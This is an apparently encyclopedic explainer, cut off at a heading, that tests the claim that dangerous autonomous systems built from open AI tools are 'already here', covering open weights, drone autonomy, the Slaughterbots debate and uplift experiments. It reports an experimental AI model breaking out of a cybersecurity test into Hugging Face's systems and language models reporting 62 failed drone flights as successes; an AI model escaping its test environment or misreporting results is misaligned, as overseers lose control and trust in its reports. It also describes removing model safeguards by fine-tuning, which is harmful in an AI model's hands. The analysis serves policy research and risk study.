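# Open AI Tools and the Claim That Dangerous Applications Are "Already Here"

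## What are open AI tools, and what can "already here" mean?

Open AI tools are AI models, software and datasets that anyone can download, run and change, together with the cheap hardware they run on. Hospitals, students, hobby pilots and small companies use them. They are also central to the claim that harmful autonomous systems are already here. A harmful autonomous system is a physical or software system that chooses and carries out damaging actions without a person directing each one. A drone that picks its own target would count, as would a program that breaks into computer networks by itself.

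George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, made a recent version of the claim at a conference in Barcelona, where he said that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). "Frontier" means the most capable AI at a given moment. The claim is hard to judge without knowing exactly what is available and how far that is from the harm people fear.

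### The layers, from weights to drones

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output, so whoever has the file has what the model learned. The developer of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, publishes this file, which lets anyone run or modify the model outside the developer's control. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor use and cut it off.

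Many people call open-weight models "open source", though most developers withhold the training data and training code. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a seven-step scale, from models no outsider can access to releases of weights, data and code with no restrictions on use. Publishing the weights is the step that matters for misuse, because anyone who downloads them avoids the cost of training, which is hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Licences offer limited protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work although the licence forbade it.

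Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held more than 200,000 text-generating models in mid-2025. The label "open model" covers a very wide range of them. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times the size of others. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the strongest open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on common tests, but many open models are small and were never meant to compete with those.

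A language model on its own answers questions. To act, it needs additional software, which developers call a harness, to pass its output to tools such as a web browser, return the results to the model, and repeat. The model and tools together form an agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction. OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025, is free agent software. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps, and works with closed or open-weight models. A timer also starts it at intervals to check files or databases without a user's request.

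Much of the danger lies in this surrounding software, according to Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge computer scientist whom Hall cites in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. In its July 2026 report *State of Open Source AI*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, reached the related conclusion that changing the harness can affect performance more than changing the model.

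The layers that matter for moving machines are mostly older. Image-recognition models find and label things in pictures, such as cars, faces or diseased leaves. Many are free, and small ones run on a phone. Open autopilot software reads a vehicle's sensors and controls its motors to keep it balanced, hold a course or follow a route. ArduPilot, a community project that began in 2009, handles aeroplanes, helicopters, boats and submarines, and by its own count more than a million vehicles carry it. ArduPilot makes no hardware, and its stated purpose is "the peaceful benefit of all". Consumer drones arrived at about the same time. In January 2010 the French company Parrot showed a four-rotor model that people could fly from a phone.

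A graphics card, or GPU, is a chip that engineers designed for video games, but it also suits the arithmetic of AI. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run open models that matched the world's best models from six to twelve months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests.

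### What changes when the weights are public

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take them back. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. In August, the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have released a corrected version but could not have changed the copies people had already downloaded. Hugging Face alone later recorded over three million downloads of the model a month. A hosting site can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but a determined user can find another copy.

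No one can centrally monitor what people do with the copies, either. The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, scan requests for signs of abuse and close accounts, but a model can run on a private computer without anyone else receiving a record of its use. Some oversight is still possible because many users download models from a hosting site or rent cloud servers to run them. A 2026 opinion article in Tech Policy Press argued that the law can apply to those companies, at least within a country's own borders.

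Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some are filters on requests and answers that run outside the model, and a person who runs the model at home can leave them out. Others are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can remove those refusals or add abilities. A hospital would also use fine-tuning to teach a model to write its medical notes, so it is not a sign of bad intent. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by accident. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and that a tamper-resistant design can at most make this laborious.

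People without the skill or patience to remove a model's safeguards can look for one that somebody else has already altered. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having no safeguards. The labels don't prove that the safeguards are gone, and the count doesn't measure how capable those models are or what people do with them. Closed models also fail when someone words a harmful request cleverly enough, but their developer may notice and can fix the fault for every user at once.

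### Why people want them

Open tools also appeal to people because no developer controls them. Privacy is perhaps the clearest benefit. *Autonomous Agent-Orchestrated Digital Twins (AADT)* (2026) describes a medical project on rare genetic disorders that ran OpenClaw entirely on local machines and sent no patient data to outside servers. Lower cost is another benefit. Mozilla estimates that the cost of open models has fallen by up to fifty-fold in three years, and finds that they now account for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of the revenue. Mozilla advocates for open AI, though the revenue figure does little to support its case.

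Researchers need access that a developer's service does not give. Casper and colleagues write mostly about the hazards of open weights, but they credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. Groups with little money can adapt an open model to a minority language that no large company serves. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, argued in a 2024 report that open weights bring more participants into AI development and reduce the dominance of a few large developers. A company that holds a model's weights is also independent of its developer, and can keep using the model after the developer raises prices or stops supporting it.

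An incident in summer 2026 shows both the benefit and the danger. An experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. Safeguards meant to stop attackers made those models refuse to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

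None of this settles whether a particular release is worth its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technology already pose.

### Autonomy comes in degrees

Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that the researchers Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The car industry has its own levels for self-driving.

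For software, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper illustrates this with a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022, keeping the agent and the request the same and changing only the user's role.

- **Operator:** the person plans the work and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on demand.
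- **Collaborator:** the two share out the tasks, and the person can edit the agent's plan or take over its work.
- **Consultant:** the agent runs the job and asks for advice. The person can pause it and request changes but cannot take the controls.
- **Approver:** the agent turns to the person only when a step is risky enough to need permission.
- **Observer:** the person can only watch.

The agent has the same abilities at every level of autonomy, so capability and autonomy are separate. Feng and colleagues give the example of a program that runs all day in the background without supervision but can only call a calculator, which makes it highly autonomous but barely capable. An agent designed to ask permission may still run effectively unattended in practice, because users approve agents' requests by default up to 93% of the time, according to Mozilla.

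A drone that photographs a farmer's field is a physical example. In manual mode, the farmer steers throughout. In assisted mode, the autopilot keeps the drone level and at a set height while the farmer decides where it goes. In autonomous mode, the farmer draws a route on a map, and the drone takes off, flies the route and lands alone. The drone still has not chosen anything, because the farmer picked the field and the path. If it also carries an image-recognition model and leaves its route to look more closely at any plant with yellowing leaves, it has begun to select what it acts on. People call both the route-following drone and this one "autonomous", but only this one makes the sort of choice that the definition of a harmful autonomous system depends on.

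### Five stages of being "here"

Like "autonomous," the phrase "already here" covers several situations that can be years apart. The five stages below are this reference's own way of sorting such claims, not an established scale.

1. **The parts exist.** Each component is on sale or free to download, whether or not anyone has combined them.
2. **Someone has demonstrated the whole.** A laboratory, company or hobbyist has made the combination work at least under test conditions.
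3. **Non-specialists can obtain it.** A person without expert training can buy, download or assemble a working version.
4. **Someone has used it at least once.** The use was for the real purpose, outside a test.
5. **It is in regular use.** People rely on it as a matter of routine.

This order is typical but not fixed. An army can routinely use a system that no amateur could obtain, so anyone who claims a system is in use also has to specify who uses it.

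The stages can be far apart. One harmless example is a private home assistant that is as capable as the largest open-weight models of 2026 and runs on one gaming graphics card. This assistant is "here" at stage one because its parts exist. The weights of one such model, GLM-5.2, are free to download, and the card is on sale. The assistant is not here at stage two, because the full model does not fit in the card's 32 gigabytes of memory. In a 2026 talk written up by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), the company founder Ahmad Osman forecast that a more efficient future model would bring equivalent ability to such a card in late 2027, an estimate he called conservative.

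A slightly less capable assistant, one that matches the best models of six to twelve months before, is at stage three, because Epoch AI estimates that anyone with the right $2,500 graphics card could already run one in 2025. This small change in the description moves the assistant two stages. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the card and the models and still disagree about whether "powerful AI at home" has arrived.

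Access also does not automatically lead to regular use, even among professionals who can choose their tools freely and have legal reasons to use them. In Mozilla's survey of more than 950 developers, 79% used open models, but only 51% had deployed them in production, meaning in a working product or service. The production figure for closed models was 63%. SlashData, which ran the survey, attributed the gap more to missing infrastructure and support than to the quality of the models.

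Kurtz's remark in Barcelona is a stage-three claim about one part of an attack. It means that anyone can obtain a model without safeguards, which is some way short of a particular person having a working attack. Even for that part, the wording slightly overstates the facts, since Kurtz described open-weight models in the same sentence as "almost as good" as the frontier.

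## What does the "already here" argument prove?

People who go further than Kurtz and say that the whole danger is present, whether from hacking agents or from weapons, rely on a longer argument, and they seldom write out its steps. Roughly, it goes:

1. The parts of a harmful autonomous system exist, and they are cheap.
2. Putting them together is easy.
3. Someone wants the result.
4. So the danger is present.

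People have made and disputed this argument for more than ten years in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Some accept the premises and conclude that governments must regulate now, while others conclude from the same premises that it is too late to regulate. The premises can't support both conclusions, so at least one side must be relying on an additional premise.

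### A forecast becomes a claim about the present

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers released the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at a conference in Buenos Aires. More than 34,000 people have signed it, and the text is on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The signatories judged autonomous weapons feasible "within years, not decades". They argued that these weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials, so once a major power began building them, every significant military could mass-produce them cheaply and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They thought it only a matter of time before the weapons reached the black market and terrorists, and asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

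The letter made a conditional forecast. In its scenario, armies build the weapons and terrorists buy them, so the forecast hardly depends on whether a hobbyist could assemble one.

The argument about cheap civilian technology came largely from the letter's critics. Evan Ackerman, an editor at the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, saw virtually no barriers to building killer robots, according to Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots*. He argued that everybody wants delivery drones, so companies will keep giving their aircraft more range and autonomy whatever diplomats decide. He concluded that engineers should work on making armed robots ethical, since "we're not going to be able to prevent them from existing", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*. James Poulos went further in The Week's *Why it's too late to prevent the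 robot apocalypse*. He pointed to Buzz, a free, open-source platform for programming swarms of robots, and reasoned that the only sure way to keep robots out of war is to shut down robotics, which nobody will do.

In 2015, people mostly cited the technology's openness as a reason not to regulate it, but campaigners for a ban later cited it as a reason to regulate.

Some critics did not rely on that premise. Tegmark (2015) reported in *Wallace defends AI weapons* that Sam Wallace, a former US army officer, called the ban proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". The philosopher Jai Galliott recommended welcoming offensive autonomous weapons, according to The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*. Simpson, in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, preferred regulation and arms control to a ban. A ban could be unwise for these reasons even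 if the weapons were still decades away.

As early as August 2016, General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said of robotic systems that decide whether to inflict harm, "It's not terribly good. But it's here". The quotation opens Scharre's (2018) slides, *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*. Strictly, Selva said that the "notion" of such a system was here. Even a generous reading puts that at stage two, a demonstration, which is far from routine use.

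### The film and its four assumptions

*Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film that the Future of Life Institute funded and released in November 2017, brought the argument to a mass audience. In it, a company shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and kills, and unknown groups later use coordinated swarms of them against politicians and students. The drones were entirely computer-generated, as Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist behind the film, told Crowder (2017) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. But Russell appears at the end of the film and tells viewers that it shows "the results of integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have".

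In the interview, Russell was more exact about what "already have" covered. He called the technology "essentially feasible" and said that no research breakthroughs remained. But he thought it would take a good team of doctoral students and postdocs to make the software work, and that a wartime crash programme might need up to two years to reach a mass-produced weapon. This is a serious argument, because money and time are usually enough when only engineering is left, and people who spoke of "decades" had no good reason for that number. Russell also warned that "you can have as much death as you want", because anyone can copy software, whereas a pilot flies only one drone. The number of attackers therefore no longer limits the number of weapons.

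Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), who had led the Pentagon working group behind US policy on autonomy in weapons, replied that December. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film "very much science fiction". Yet he accepted that the technology existed. He described the means of turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons as "already too ubiquitous to stop", in a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots*. The following April, he told an interviewer in Michigan Public's *Autonomous Weapons Would Take Warfare To A New Domain, Without Humans* (2018) that he had needed about three minutes to find all the free tools online.

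Scharre's quarrel was with four other things that the film takes for granted:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

He rated these from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Each depends heavily on what governments, armies and terrorist groups do, and a complete list of cheap parts doesn't settle any of them.

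A month later, Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2018) replied in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'* that small lethal drones were already in production, citing Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone. They added that in 2016 the US military had released 103 small unarmed drones from fighter jets and had them coordinate in flight. Switchblade still depended on a radio link, so it was not a slaughterbot. Russell and his co-authors argued that the factories existed and that an arms race would add autonomy and lower the price.

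Scharre had noted that the US government was working on many ways to jam or shoot down small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Russell and his co-authors pointed to the Blitz. Britain had every reason to want protection from German bombers, yet after 40,000 sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, worse than nine months earlier. The comparison shows that wanting a defence doesn't produce one quickly, but not how drones would fare. Experience since then partly supports both sides. Choussat (2026), who studies military technology at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, reports that three quarters of some types of drone never reach their targets. He also argues that the usual countermeasures protect particular places and would cover a city badly.

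Russell and his co-authors were weakest on terrorists' access. They cited an estimate that Islamic State's budget for 2015 was $2 billion, and said this would probably buy millions of such weapons "if they were available on the black market". But the weapons become cheap only after manufacturers make them in bulk, and terrorists can buy them only after a government has let that happen. Russell and his co-authors more or less accept this, since their larger claim is that an arms race between states would shift power to non-state actors, meaning people or groups who act without a government's authority. That is a respectable argument for a treaty, but it doesn't show that anything is already here, because it depends on a decision that governments could still decline to take.

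Scharre's February 2018 rejoinder, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, left the two sides closer than their papers' titles suggest. He wrote that people who agree on what is technologically feasible can still disagree about what societies will do with it. After 13 homemade drones attacked a Russian air base in Syria, Scharre expected more such attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, and eventually true swarms. He doubted only that non-state actors would reach a scale that could reasonably be called "weapons of mass destruction". An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that armed autonomous swarms belong in that category anyway, because a swarm can grow past any casualty threshold. This may be true of a large enough swarm, but it doesn't establish who could assemble one.

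### One drone or ten thousand

In May 2022, Russell argued in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* that open-source AI and lightweight processors now let people convert civilian drones into autonomous weapons. Commercial drones could already steer around dense obstacles and lock on to a particular person. Once somebody adapts such software for killing, he wrote, its spread around the world is inevitable.

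Russell distinguished small numbers of weapons from large ones. He saw no obvious way to prevent people from making a few, but he thought a few autonomous drones would not be a very different threat from a few piloted ones, which armed groups can already deploy. He worried instead about swarms large enough to kill tens of thousands of people or more. These require hardware in bulk, so he proposed controlling the drones instead of the code.

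Combined with this, a remark Russell made in 2017 is a problem for the general argument. He told Crowder that anyone building a few dozen drones may as well have people fly them, and that autonomy becomes necessary only at a scale of tens of thousands. Putting the parts together may be easy for a handful of drones, but there is little reason to make them autonomous. With ten thousand drones the reason is strong, but the builder must also manufacture, test and move them without attracting attention, and free software is little help with that. If autonomy is easy to build for one drone but wanted only for ten thousand, premises 2 and 3 are about different weapons, and no conclusion follows from combining them.

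There are still sound reasons to want autonomy in even a small number of drones. Russell noted that a drone without a communication link is harder to jam or trace, which could appeal to an assassin. Choussat adds that heavy jamming in current wars is pushing drone makers towards autonomy in any case. These reasons support an argument about assassination and small attacks, but mass killing would need a separate one.

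### "The only barrier is integration"

In July 2026, Choussat made perhaps the most forceful recent case that dangerous applications are "already here". He wrote that most of the necessary technology exists and that "the only barrier to weaponization is integration".

An obvious objection is that armies at war have every reason to use fully autonomous drones, yet people still pilot most of the small ones. A similar argument appeared in a reply to the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*. Three years after *Slaughterbots*, nobody was openly building such drones, so perhaps they were not as easy or as useful as people had claimed. Choussat gives a better answer than any in the 2017 exchange. Armies keep human pilots because a battlefield is full of camouflage, decoys and friendly troops, which machines still cannot reliably tell apart. An attacker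 who does not care whom he kills does not have that problem, so the lack of autonomous drones at the front is weak evidence about cruder, indiscriminate ones.

The claim that only integration remains is harder to accept. Choussat counts improving navigation and fitting everything into a small, energy-efficient machine as integration, but these are engineering problems and may not be small ones. He describes the technology as "already—or very nearly—ready", and the qualification "or very nearly" could account for much of the disagreement about stages. He also expects the United States and China to be first with fully autonomous drones because they have precision manufacturing and frontier AI. That would be odd if only assembly remained, though he may be thinking of more discriminating military drones.

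Choussat partly concedes the point about motive. He thinks that ethics and military opportunity cost (the better uses an army has for its money and engineers) hold these weapons back more than engineering does, and that most countries don't want to build them. So premise 3 is mostly false for now, at least for states. He expects this to change, and calls cheap swarms that anyone can get "inevitable", whether in 5, 10 or 15 years. Yet he asks for action today because non-proliferation and investment in defence can work only while the threat is unrealised, so his case for urgency depends on the weapons not being here yet.

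### Where "here" changes its meaning

Premise 1 is a stage-one claim that the parts exist. Premise 2 leads to stage two if it means that experts could make the whole system work, and to stage three only if non-specialists could too. Russell's team of doctoral students and postdocs would not meet the stage-three standard. Premise 3 adds a motive, but stage four also requires that the people who want the weapon can get it, prefer it to a gun or a piloted drone, and carry out the attack without failing or getting caught.

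A defender of the argument could object that "danger" never meant actual harm, since a gas leak is dangerous before anybody strikes a match. That's fair, and on this reading the conclusion more or less follows. If the parts are cheap, assembly is easy and someone wants the result, then nothing technical prevents an attack. But this conclusion is much weaker. It doesn't establish how likely an attack is or how large it would be, which a government needs to know before it restricts a technology that millions of people use for other purposes.

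Writers switch between the readings, sometimes within a paragraph. In *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*, Weaver (2017) called autonomous weapons "a real threat today" but acknowledged two sentences later that the technology "may not be widely available now". In his Mind Matters article, Robert Marks, an engineering professor at Baylor University, put the heading "Killer AI Is Already Here" above a sentence beginning "Given enough time for development". The heading suggests a working weapon, but the sentence describes only stage one.

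Demonstrations can be over-read in a similar way. In March 2024 the engineer Luis Wenus and a colleague set up a small commercial drone to recognise people and chase them, as a game. Live Science's *AI drone that could hunt and kill people built in just hours* (2024) and Wenus both presented this as a warning. The drone was unarmed and the test showed only pursuit, so it put one part of a weapon at stage two. It did not demonstrate the killing mentioned in the headline. The build took hours for an experienced engineer, and Wenus said that building such a system takes technical knowledge.

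Evidence about one kind of user can also be mistaken for evidence about another. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute released a sequel to its film. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, recalled that critics had called the first film unrealistic and answered that "slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield" since. If a military force has used a weapon that picks its own human targets, that force has reached stage four. But the original film was about unknown groups killing civilians in large numbers, and Scharre's four assumptions concerned that scenario. Jones's definition of "slaughterbots", weapons that use AI to identify, select and kill people without human intervention, covers both cases, so battlefield use appears to vindicate the whole film when it bears on only part of it.

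The same ambiguity can make a consistent writer look inconsistent. In 2017 Scharre wrote in Time about the difficulty of banning "a weapon that doesn't yet exist", and in the same year he called the underlying technology too ubiquitous to stop. These claims are compatible because the technology can be widespread before the weapon exists.

### Regulate now, or too late?

Diplomats first discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014. According to UN Geneva (2025), nobody was using such weapons in conflicts then, and the view was that countries should act before anyone did. By 2025, AI-enabled targeting was in use on the battlefield, which made calls for rules more urgent, and the UN secretary-general wanted a binding agreement by 2026. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (August 2026) covers a joint statement by the two organizations that includes the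 phrase "already well underway". Advocates have therefore used both the absence of these weapons and their presence as reasons for rules.

A rule that prevents a weapon from appearing is different from a rule that limits the use of an existing one, and it needs different reasons. A reader may suspect that no evidence could ever count against such a conclusion. That would be a fair objection if the rules were the same in both cases, but they need not be.

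Fatalists say the danger is already here to argue that it is too late to prevent it. Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey* reports that Palmer Luckey, who makes autonomous weapons and so has an interest in the matter, answers worries about opening Pandora's box by saying it "was opened a long time ago". He is plainly right about some weapons. Scharre said in 2018 that at least 30 countries had defensive systems that could target incoming missiles on their own under human supervision. That puts governments' missile defence at stage five, but it doesn't show that it is too late to keep other weapons from other people.

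A defender of "regulate now" has to identify a step toward the harm that people have not yet taken, and show that a rule could block it without unacceptable drawbacks. Russell comes closest. He concedes that the code is already available and focuses on mass production, with chemical weapons as his precedent. He told Crowder that these weapons are low-tech and their recipes are public, yet the treaty against them has kept large quantities off the market. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a very large order of a chemical precursor stands out, while a large order of drones may not. Russell himself observes that companies now routinely fly more than 3,000 drones at a time in displays. Whether hardware controls or treaty talks could deal with this is a practical question that the "already here" premise does not settle.

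A defender of "too late" has to show that no such step is left, and that slowing or shrinking the threat is worth nothing. The availability of free software and cheap drones doesn't show either. Even proving that a ban would be useless is not enough, as Vice remarked in 2015 when discussing Ackerman's article, because a useless ban might also be harmless. The defender must also show that a ban would do harm. Scharre described one such harm in Time, where he argued that a country that keeps to a treaty while its rivals cheat might lose a war. He concluded that treaties *alone* won't stop rogue regimes and terrorists, which leaves room for other measures, and he told his radio interviewer that "We're not at the mercy of it".

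The AI researchers Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues take a position between these two. They accept that a ban on autonomous weapons won't win support because the weapons are already too common and too useful, and conclude that governments should limit how armies use them and how much autonomy they have. This conclusion requires much weaker assumptions than either extreme, since a government can restrict a weapon's use long after it can no longer prevent its development.

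Weaver and Wenus drew another conclusion, that societies should build defences. Preparation can begin before an attack and remains useful after one. But supporters of this conclusion must also argue that the defences would work in ordinary streets at a price cities can afford. Weaver called this "a hard research problem". In 2017 he could point to military research on protecting convoys from swarms, but to nothing equivalent for civilian places. People there would consider a million-dollar system outrageously expensive, and nobody can simply open fire.

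## How much do open tools reduce the skill needed to build a harmful system?

One premise of the "already here" argument is that putting the parts together is easy, which experiments can test fairly directly. In 2018 a US general worried that armed groups outside government would get AI-enabled battlefield technology. Brookings' *Cascading chaos*, a commentary in a 2022 series on such groups, answered, "That day is here," and argued that cheap commercial technology had lowered the barrier to entry. It counted 440 cases of such groups using drones, but acknowledged that drones had spread without needing AI.

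Whether AI lowered the barrier depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with a tool than with what was available before. A low barrier is not evidence that AI lowered it.

### What a builder needs

Anyone who builds a harmful autonomous system needs knowledge, software, materials, practical skill, a way to test the result, and secrecy. Open AI tools help much more with some of these than with others.

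Open tools reduce the skill needed most in software, because language models write code and a free autopilot or image-recognition model is already a finished product. They also supply a great deal of knowledge, since a model can explain a subject and answer endless follow-up questions, though a beginner may not notice when an answer is wrong. They help less with materials, because a model can name a part but the user still has to obtain it. Practical skills, such as soldering or keeping a laboratory sample clean, are hard to learn from text.

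A builder can test code in a free simulator, but testing a machine takes space, time and spare parts. Using a downloaded model can keep the builder's questions private, but other people can still see purchases and test flights.

Building a hacking agent takes almost no materials or manual skill, so AI could help with nearly everything on the list. Building a drone takes both, although shops sell most of the hardware ready-made.

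### When every step has to work

Suppose that a project fails if any one of its steps fails. If the steps are also independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds at another, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a project has three steps, with invented chances of success of 0.2 for the software, 0.5 for the materials and 0.3 for making the machine work outdoors, the overall chance of success is their product, 0.03. An AI model that raises the first chance to 0.9 raises the overall chance to 0.135, which is 4.5 times as high, but more than six projects in seven still fail. Even a model that made the software certain to work would raise the overall chance only to 0.15, a fivefold increase. The most that improving any single step can multiply the overall chance by is 1 divided by that step's original chance, so help can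 make the most difference at the step where people are most likely to fail.

AI raises the chance of success much more when it helps with several steps at once, because the gains multiply. If the model also raised the other two chances to 0.7 and 0.4, P would be 0.252, or 8.4 times the starting figure, although neither extra improvement looks impressive by itself. This effect is especially strong in long projects. Ten steps with a 0.8 chance each give an overall chance of about 0.11. Making one step certain increases that to 0.13, while raising all ten to 0.9 increases it to 0.35.

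Real steps are not independent, however. People who are careful at one task tend to be careful at the next, so multiplying the chances of passing each step makes overall success look rarer than it is. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, accounted for this when planning a laboratory trial. They guessed that beginners without AI would have a 53%, 58.5% and 42% chance of passing the three core tasks, which multiply to 13.0%. Assuming that people who passed the first task would be more likely to pass the third raised this figure to 18.8%. For beginners with AI, the same assumption raised the figure from 31.2% to 40.4%. The expected uplift from AI therefore fell from 2.4-fold to about 2.1-fold.

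Dependence between steps can also hurt the builder. A test flight makes a drone more likely to work but also more likely to be noticed. One wrong answer from a model can spoil several steps if the builder doesn't recognise the error.

A tool that only saves time can still raise someone's odds of success by allowing more attempts. A person with a one-in-five chance per attempt who can make five independent attempts succeeds about two times in three.

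*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies similar step-by-step reasoning to whole categories of attack. It starts from a baseline in which attackers use little or no AI. Experts then estimate how AI changes factors such as the frequency of attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage, and a computer simulation carries their uncertainty through to the total risk estimate. Frequency matters because even a small P can produce incidents if enough people try, and how many try depends on motives and deterrence as well as skill.

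### How researchers measure uplift

The cleanest way to measure how much AI reduces the skill needed is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare how many finish the task. They can report the result as a ratio or as a difference, and the choice affects how alarming it looks. For example, a hypothetical rise in the completion rate from 3% to 13.5% is a 4.5-fold increase, or a gain of 10.5 percentage points.

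The "without AI" baseline is usually the ordinary internet. That makes sense for measuring what AI has changed, but it is the wrong baseline for deciding whether to release another open model, because people can already download others. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more relevant comparison. To judge marginal risk, the company tested whether its new model, Beam, gave a novice more help than the existing Chinese model Kimi K3 in planning a biological weapon on paper. The trial was very small and involved no laboratory work, and Reflection says the results are not statistically significant.

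### A robot dog and a drone

If only integration remains, as Choussat argued, it matters how long beginners take to connect software to an unfamiliar machine. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured this with a harmless task. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams. Each team had one day to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Anthropic's closed model Claude, and the other had the internet.

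The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team followed incorrect online advice on that step until the organisers gave it a hint. Once that team had a video feed, it wrote its steering program faster than the team with Claude. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

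With only two teams, luck or one talented member could account for much of the gap. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so the team working without it may have been unusually slow. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. The multiplied-steps model also depends on the chance of success, which saving time doesn't necessarily raise.

In a second *Project Fetch* experiment, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, attempt most of the same tasks with little human involvement. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed in 2025, the model took under ten minutes on average. The team with AI had needed 181 minutes, and the team without it had needed 361.

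The model still couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back, though a researcher with more robotics experience programmed the full task. In less than a year, then, connecting and programming this particular robot had come to require almost no skill. But the robot was a finished commercial product, and nobody in either experiment had to design or build one.

Drone software shows a similar division between what AI adds and what already existed. In *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), Peter Burke, an engineering professor in California, had AI models write every line of a control station, the program a pilot uses to follow a drone on a map and send it to a chosen point. The work took him about 100 hours, much of it spent waiting for the models to reply. He estimates that his students had needed about 2,000 hours to build a very similar system.

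A twentyfold saving is large even if Burke's estimate, which he derived from course credits, is rough. But Burke was an expert who had already led the building of such a system, so he knew what to ask for and could tell when something was wrong, as when the drone ignored a command to take off. He had no control group and did not test beginners. The AI-written code, about 10,000 lines, also relied on the free ArduPilot autopilot, which has about a million lines. Burke thought that AI could not yet write an autopilot from scratch. Years earlier, volunteers had solved most of the problem of keeping a drone in the air, so AI did not lower that part of the barrier.

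Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) included some open-weight models in a follow-up, *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*. They built software that lets a language model fly a drone by calling functions such as "take off", and ran more than 1,000 test flights, nearly all simulated. Eight of eleven models from the leading American companies passed at least 90% of routine missions on ArduPilot.

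Small open-weight models running on a laptop did far worse. Three of them passed a combined 5 of 24 flights, at least two of them only because the surrounding software blocked a forbidden command. Size seems to matter more than openness, because DeepSeek's much larger V4 Pro flew a real drone inside a netted cage on its fifth attempt.

Of the 124 flights that failed, the models reported 62 as successes. Ramos Silva and Burke caught this because they judged each flight by its recorded data. A beginner who trusted the model's report would think a failed test had succeeded, so AI help with the software may not make testing any easier. The models flew by position readings rather than camera images, so the study did not test whether they could recognise a target.

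### Beginners against practice networks

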